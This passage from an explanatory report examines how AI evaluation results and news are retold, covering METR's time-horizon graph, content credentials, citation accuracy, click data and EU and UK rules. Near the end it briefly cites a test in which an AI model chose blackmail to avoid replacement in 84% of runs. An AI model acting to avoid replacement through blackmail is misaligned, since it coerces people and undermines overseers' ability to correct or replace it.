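ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed the data to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR had described the slope of the trend as more important than any single model's horizon. When METR re-estimated 14 models in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old intervals.

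The growth rate of AI time horizons also needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Retellings have also confused the long-run trend with the recent one. METR's long-run estimate was that time horizons doubled every six to seven months, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, both state that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the recent pace. Newsroom America was retelling an MIT Technology Review article, which may also be Faisal's source.

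Faisal's headline also omits the 50% and the type of task, but the news behind it was real. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Faisal reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update also included tasks that need judgment, and AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

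### Sceptical misreadings

Sceptics have concluded too much from the graph's limitations. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have led with a different result from the 2025 paper, in which no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which are more like real work. The comparison is fair, and METR reports that AI does worse on messy tasks. But the 30% figure is for models from early 2025 or earlier, so it shows how much benchmarks and real work differed then, not what AI can do now.

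In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used newer data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI for research. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam expected from the METR trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence that self-contained tasks make AI look more capable than it is at everyday research. It does not show that METR's chart is wrong, because other people had estimated the long horizons from a general capability score, which is not what METR measured.

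Other people think METR's method makes AI look worse than it is. It requires the AI to succeed half the time, but METR's human testers failed many of the longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares the AI's results with the testers' results. The number in the title is more than 800,000 years. But if better-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, this method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes. The defence offered for the method is that its forecast of when AI would match people moved only from early to late 2026. The gap between the two horizons is a good reason not to quote any horizon without explaining how it was calculated.

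### Corrections that described the wrong graph

METR has done more than most organisations to correct misreadings of its work. It put questions and answers beside the graph, published clarifications in January 2026 and gave interviews to the press. Thompson, a journalist who has written about the myths surrounding the graph, quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx as telling MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph".

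That interview appeared in a February 2026 article whose headline, "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI", doesn't name the graph. Two short digests of the article then described the wrong graph. *MIT Review Explains AI's Most Misunderstood Graph* (2026) describes it as the benchmark chart that accompanies every major model release. AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* correctly names METR but describes "a bar chart" of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve. Neither mentions human working time. AInauten News lists the article as its only source, but its digest may be based on little more than the headline and opening lines.

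## Attempts to keep sources attached, and how well they work

AInauten News named the article it was summarising but described the wrong graph. Its readers knew where the item came from, but had no way to see which of its sentences the article supported. Most attempts to keep sources attached record either where a summary came from or which of its sentences the source supports, but not both.

File provenance shows who made a file, with what tool, and whether anyone has changed it since. Claim provenance shows which passage of which source supports a particular sentence. A picture editor mainly needs file provenance, to find out whether a photograph came from a camera. Someone reading an AI summary on a website mainly needs claim provenance, because they already know where the summary came from but not whether it matches the paper.

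### How content credentials work

The best-known standard for file provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its records are called Content Credentials. For an AI-made podcast they would work like this:

1. The software that generates the audio writes down facts about it, such as the date, the name of the program, and that a model produced the voices.
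2. It computes a hash of the audio, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the organisation that holds it.
4. It stores the signed record, called a manifest, in the file. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest and keeps the old one.
5. The listener's app recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

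The manifest is easy to lose. A platform can discard it when converting the audio to another format, and a file without one could be an old recording or AI audio whose manifest somebody removed. The standard allows for a watermark in the sound that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest, but this works only if the maker added the watermark.

Even a perfect credential doesn't show that the content is accurate. Suppose Google had signed the podcast in which the hosts went from a volcanic feature on Mars to the possibility of life there, which was not in the scientists' paper. Every check in step 5 would pass, because the signature covers all the audio, including the invented passage. The manifest could also list the paper as an "ingredient", the standard's word for a file used to make another. That would lead someone who had only the downloaded audio to the right paper, but they would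 still have to read it to learn that the podcast's ending had no basis in it.

### Do the citations in AI answers hold up?

The most common way to keep a source attached to a claim is the link that an AI assistant puts beside a sentence, but sometimes the link doesn't work. In March 2025 the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify and link to each article. For 154 of the 200 excerpts given to xAI's Grok 3, the citations led to error pages.

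That model is long out of date. Broken links are the easiest citation fault to fix, because software can request every address before it shows the answer. It is harder for software to distinguish an invented address from a page that the publisher has deleted. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) focuses on broken links and notes that existing benchmarks for research agents do not check whether the cited pages exist.

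Those benchmarks test whether the cited page supports the claim. In one set of results that the paper quotes, the share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would have eleven inaccurate ones from Deep Research and three from Claude. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. That score is based on a marking scheme, so it doesn't mean that a third of the citations were wrong.

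Research agents can lose citations before the user sees anything, because several models pass material to one another. In one such step, software replaces a web page with a summary. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received, and finds three kinds of fault. Some sentences are not fully supported by that material. Others are supported, but the supporting material arrived without a citation. In the remaining faulty sentences, the citation arrived and the agent dropped all or part of it. Anyone trying to repair such a system needs to know which fault occurred, since improving the final writing step cannot restore a citation lost two steps earlier.

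An AI assistant may also cite different sources when asked the same question again. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that earlier research on citation accuracy never examined whether assistants cite the same pages each time. If the pages vary, a test that asks each question once records only one possible set of citations, and two readers who ask the same question may have different evidence to check.

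A citation can also be real and accurate but lead only to another retelling. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular AI search engines cited AI-generated pages in answers about politics, health and the environment. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the broadcasters' audit, describes an extreme example in which Gemini stated that Denmark and Greenland had consistently said the island was not for sale, and cited a shared Gemini chat. The statement was true and the chat may well have supported it, so a test of citation support could have passed the answer even though Gemini was citing its own output.

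### Few people open the source

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. On Google result pages with an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*, an article by the marketing agency TechWyse, adds that people ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

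The Pew figures alone can't show that summaries cause people to click less, because Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need no further reading. TechWyse also describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,000 Americans, in which AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% without making people more satisfied. Search Engine Journal, apparently writing about the same experiment, reports that clicks rose 38% when the researchers removed the summaries. The two figures don't match, because undoing a 39.8% cut would raise clicks by 66%. The accounts may draw on different drafts or measures, but readers would have to open the study to find out.

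Click-through rates on ordinary results may be recovering for searches with an AI summary. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) quotes the marketing firm Seer Interactive, which measured a rise from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, still below the 3.2% of January 2025. Seer's figures for July 2025 are inconsistent, at 0.57% in an earlier chart and 1.8% in a later one.

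Until 1 December 2026, site owners could not see how often people clicked through from Google's AI answers to their pages. The reports Google announced in June, in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), counted only how often pages appeared. Google has now added clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Google says that half of the sites that appear in its AI search features every day have a higher click rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, did not see this on most of the sites checked, but warned that they were not a fair sample of the web. Southern's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (2026) reports a similar result from ten sites.

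Google's statement and these small checks can all be right. If half of the sites do better in AI answers, a handful of publishers could easily be in the other half. The statement also counts a tiny site and a national newspaper equally, so it does not show what happens to most clicks. None of these rates can be compared with Pew's 1%, which is the share of visits in which a person clicked any link in the summary.

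Even professionals sometimes skip the source. In *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, Gorchinskaya describes asking an audience of media people and diplomats whether they had ever acted on a fact from generative AI without going to the primary source. Most raised their hands. One instance was enough for a yes, but the result is consistent with the browsing data.

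Naming the source in the sentence matters more than linking to it. Someone who reads "according to Nvidia" can take Nvidia's interests into account without clicking anything, whereas a bracketed citation number gives that information only to the few readers who open it.

### Rules in force in December 2026

Several legal deadlines fell in the first days of December. Most of the rules concern files, or whether AI made a text, and only the British one reaches individual claims:

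| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU: machine-readable marking of AI output | In force for new systems since 2 August and for older ones since 2 December | Files and generated text |
| EU: disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text | In force since 2 August | The work as a whole |
| UK: attribution in Google's AI search features | Google had to comply by 3 December | Links between answers and sources |
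| Podcast platforms' AI labels | Each platform sets its own | Shows and episodes |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must disclose that the content is artificial. The law firm Cobalt says that systems already on the market on 2 August had four extra months to add the marking, and that nobody has to mark content already in circulation by then. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code describes how companies can comply, including by using several layers of marking in case one is lost.

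The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) came out less than two weeks before the duties began. Officials wrote in the accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language, but the duties took effect regardless.

In *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, the law firm Paul, Weiss sums up the article's purpose as "People must know when AI is involved." The article does not cover whether a sentence is true or where it came from. PulseAugur's item on NotebookLM already made the kind of disclosure the law wants, but its summary still obscured who had complained. The law also does not address distortions that people introduced, such as the headlines about blackmail.

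The software company Usercentrics notes that the Act exempts text from disclosure if a human reviews it before publication. Making an editor responsible is sensible, but an editor can approve a summary without opening the paper. The Act defines deepfakes as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Two invented podcast hosts don't imitate any real person, so the disclosure duty may not cover them, although the marking duty covers synthetic audio in general.

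Labeling a podcast as AI-generated might not make listeners more careful. In Hebbel-Seeger's experiment, people who knew that AI had made a podcast felt less need to check its facts.

#### The UK's requirement on Google

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, can set rules for companies with a dominant position in a digital market, and it imposed its first such rule on Google on 3 June 2026. The CMA explains the decision in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features and give users a clear way to reach it. Publishers also gain the right to keep their content out of Google's AI, though Google has three more months to let them do this page by page. The CMA's list of duties, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), also requires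 Google to provide detailed figures on how users engage with publishers' content. Google began showing clicks two days before its deadline.

The CMA weakened or clarified several parts after Google objected. Its draft guidance had referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google argued that nobody could easily determine which sources did, and that it might have to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones. The CMA agreed that the term was ambiguous and removed it. The broadcasters' examples partly support Google's argument. Perplexity attached 19 links to an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar but used only three, and Gemini gave 20 sources for an answer about bird flu, although one page covered all the main symptoms.

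The CMA also dropped a reference to publishing measurements of how factual the AI answers are. Google had called such data commercially sensitive and useless to publishers. The CMA accepted that Google could be put at a disadvantage if it alone had to disclose the data, and said it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. The broadcasters' audit found by far the most sourcing problems in Gemini, but it tested the Gemini assistant and left out the summaries in Google Search, so it does not show whether those summaries are less factual than comparable services. Google must still explain how it checks factuality, according to the CMA's short guide, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), but readers will not see the results.

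Some publishers wanted a formal process for correcting misattributed content. The CMA thought this would be too burdensome for Google, which might have to handle complaints about a sizeable share of several billion websites. Google will keep its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a publisher who is still unhappy can withdraw the affected page.

Withdrawing from AI answers protects a publisher but may leave readers worse off. *Synthetic Sources?* cites research in which reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation did. If careful publishers leave, the answers will draw more heavily on the sources that remain. But Gorchinskaya argues that newsrooms will collapse if readers stay with AI assistants instead of visiting news sites, which would also remove good sources. The CMA hopes that control over their content will give publishers the bargaining power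 to get paid.

The requirement also protects publishers rather than the people whose findings they report. The CMA counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, including sites that only repeat what others have reported. In the broadcasters' audit, Copilot credited a claim about climate change and forest fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. An answer like that could name the publisher and link to the right article but still give readers the wrong source for the claim.

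#### Podcast platforms

Podcast platforms have done less to keep sources attached. In 2025, Apple's guidelines required creators to disclose prominently when AI had generated a material part of the audio. Spotify required no disclosure when the Tow Center uploaded its test podcast in 2024. These labels concern the voice, so a show could comply while repeating a newspaper's story without credit, as episodes of Daily News Now did.

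They also depend on honest creators. One show that Podnews found on Meta's servers belongs to a man who says he runs a podcast network and has a university partner for internships. Podnews asks whether he exists. Content credentials could help, because the company that generates the voices can sign the file without relying on the uploader. But the credentials would identify the software, not the person who chose the topic and the sources.

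### What producers can do

The broadcasters' toolkit describes what a good AI answer to a news question looks like and sorts faults into 38 types, 14 of them about sourcing. Under its checklist, sources should support every key claim, contain the specific information they are cited for, and be easy to open. Assistants should also disclose their sources' affiliations and convey the right level of certainty. The toolkit covers a claim's source and certainty directly, and its size and conditions under the heading of context.

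An answer can cite its source and still misrepresent it. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed for 2024. Both numbers were in the cited source, so a check that only looked for them there would have missed the problem. The answer left out that only 29 of the events had enough data to judge. It implies a share of 11%, but climate change had intensified 86% of the events that could be assessed.

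The toolkit is more useful for diagnosing faults than for preventing them. Its makers call it neither definitive nor exhaustive, and nobody seems to have tested whether assistants improve when developers use it. Grading is expensive because it requires people who know the story, and telling an assistant to follow the whole list might do little. Plain requests for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, while checking and rewriting finished sentences worked better in podcast scripts.

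#### A manifest for a paper's retellings

Producers can also record what they gave the AI. Dai, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Reel*, built software that turns a scientific paper into a poster, a narrated video and blog articles in English and Chinese. It reads the PDF once and uses the same extracted text, figures and summary in all the later steps. It also writes a manifest with the PDF's checksum, a hash that identifies the exact file. The researchers recommend that users keep this manifest and note which software version, language model and synthetic voice they used.

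Because papers change, a checksum could help viewers tell which version a video describes. Alessa and colleagues, for example, added their shopping experiment after submitting their paper, so a video made from the first version would legitimately differ from one made from the published paper.

The system also provides limited claim provenance. Another file links each section of the poster to the matching part of the video and blog, so someone who doubts the poster can find a longer explanation, though that explanation is also machine-made. Before release, the software compares the numbers in the English and Chinese articles. This catches an error in one language but misses an error in the shared summary, which would appear in both.

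Dai and colleagues had AI judges score the posters without seeing the papers, so the ratings are weak evidence that the posters are faithful to them. In a separate quiz, an AI reader answered questions about the paper from the poster alone. It got 57% of the detail questions right with the system's best posters and 55% with the scientists' own, so people also leave out a great deal when they make a poster.

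The full set takes about 89 minutes of computing per paper, almost none of it for the manifest. The manifest's main weakness is that it is a separate file, so someone who uploads only the video leaves it behind unless they also sign the checksum into the video's content credentials or put it in the description. Few viewers would know what to do with a checksum, so a plain link to the paper and its version would serve most of them better.

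#### Conditions beside the number

AI companies could make their reports harder to misquote by putting the test conditions in the same sentence as the result. Anthropic's "84%" would become "84% of runs in a fictional company where the only options were blackmail or replacement". The British trial of health press releases gives some reason to expect this to help, since cautious wording within the main claim survived much more often than a separate caveat.

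Including a result's conditions in its wording would not always keep them attached. METR calls its measure a "50% time horizon", but retellings dropped the 50%. Long qualifiers would also make a table of forty results hard to read, and marketing departments will prefer the short number. Companies could reserve the fuller wording for the few results most likely to reach the news. Before publication, they could also give several AI summarisers a system card with and without the fuller wording, and count how many conditions appear in the summaries of each version.
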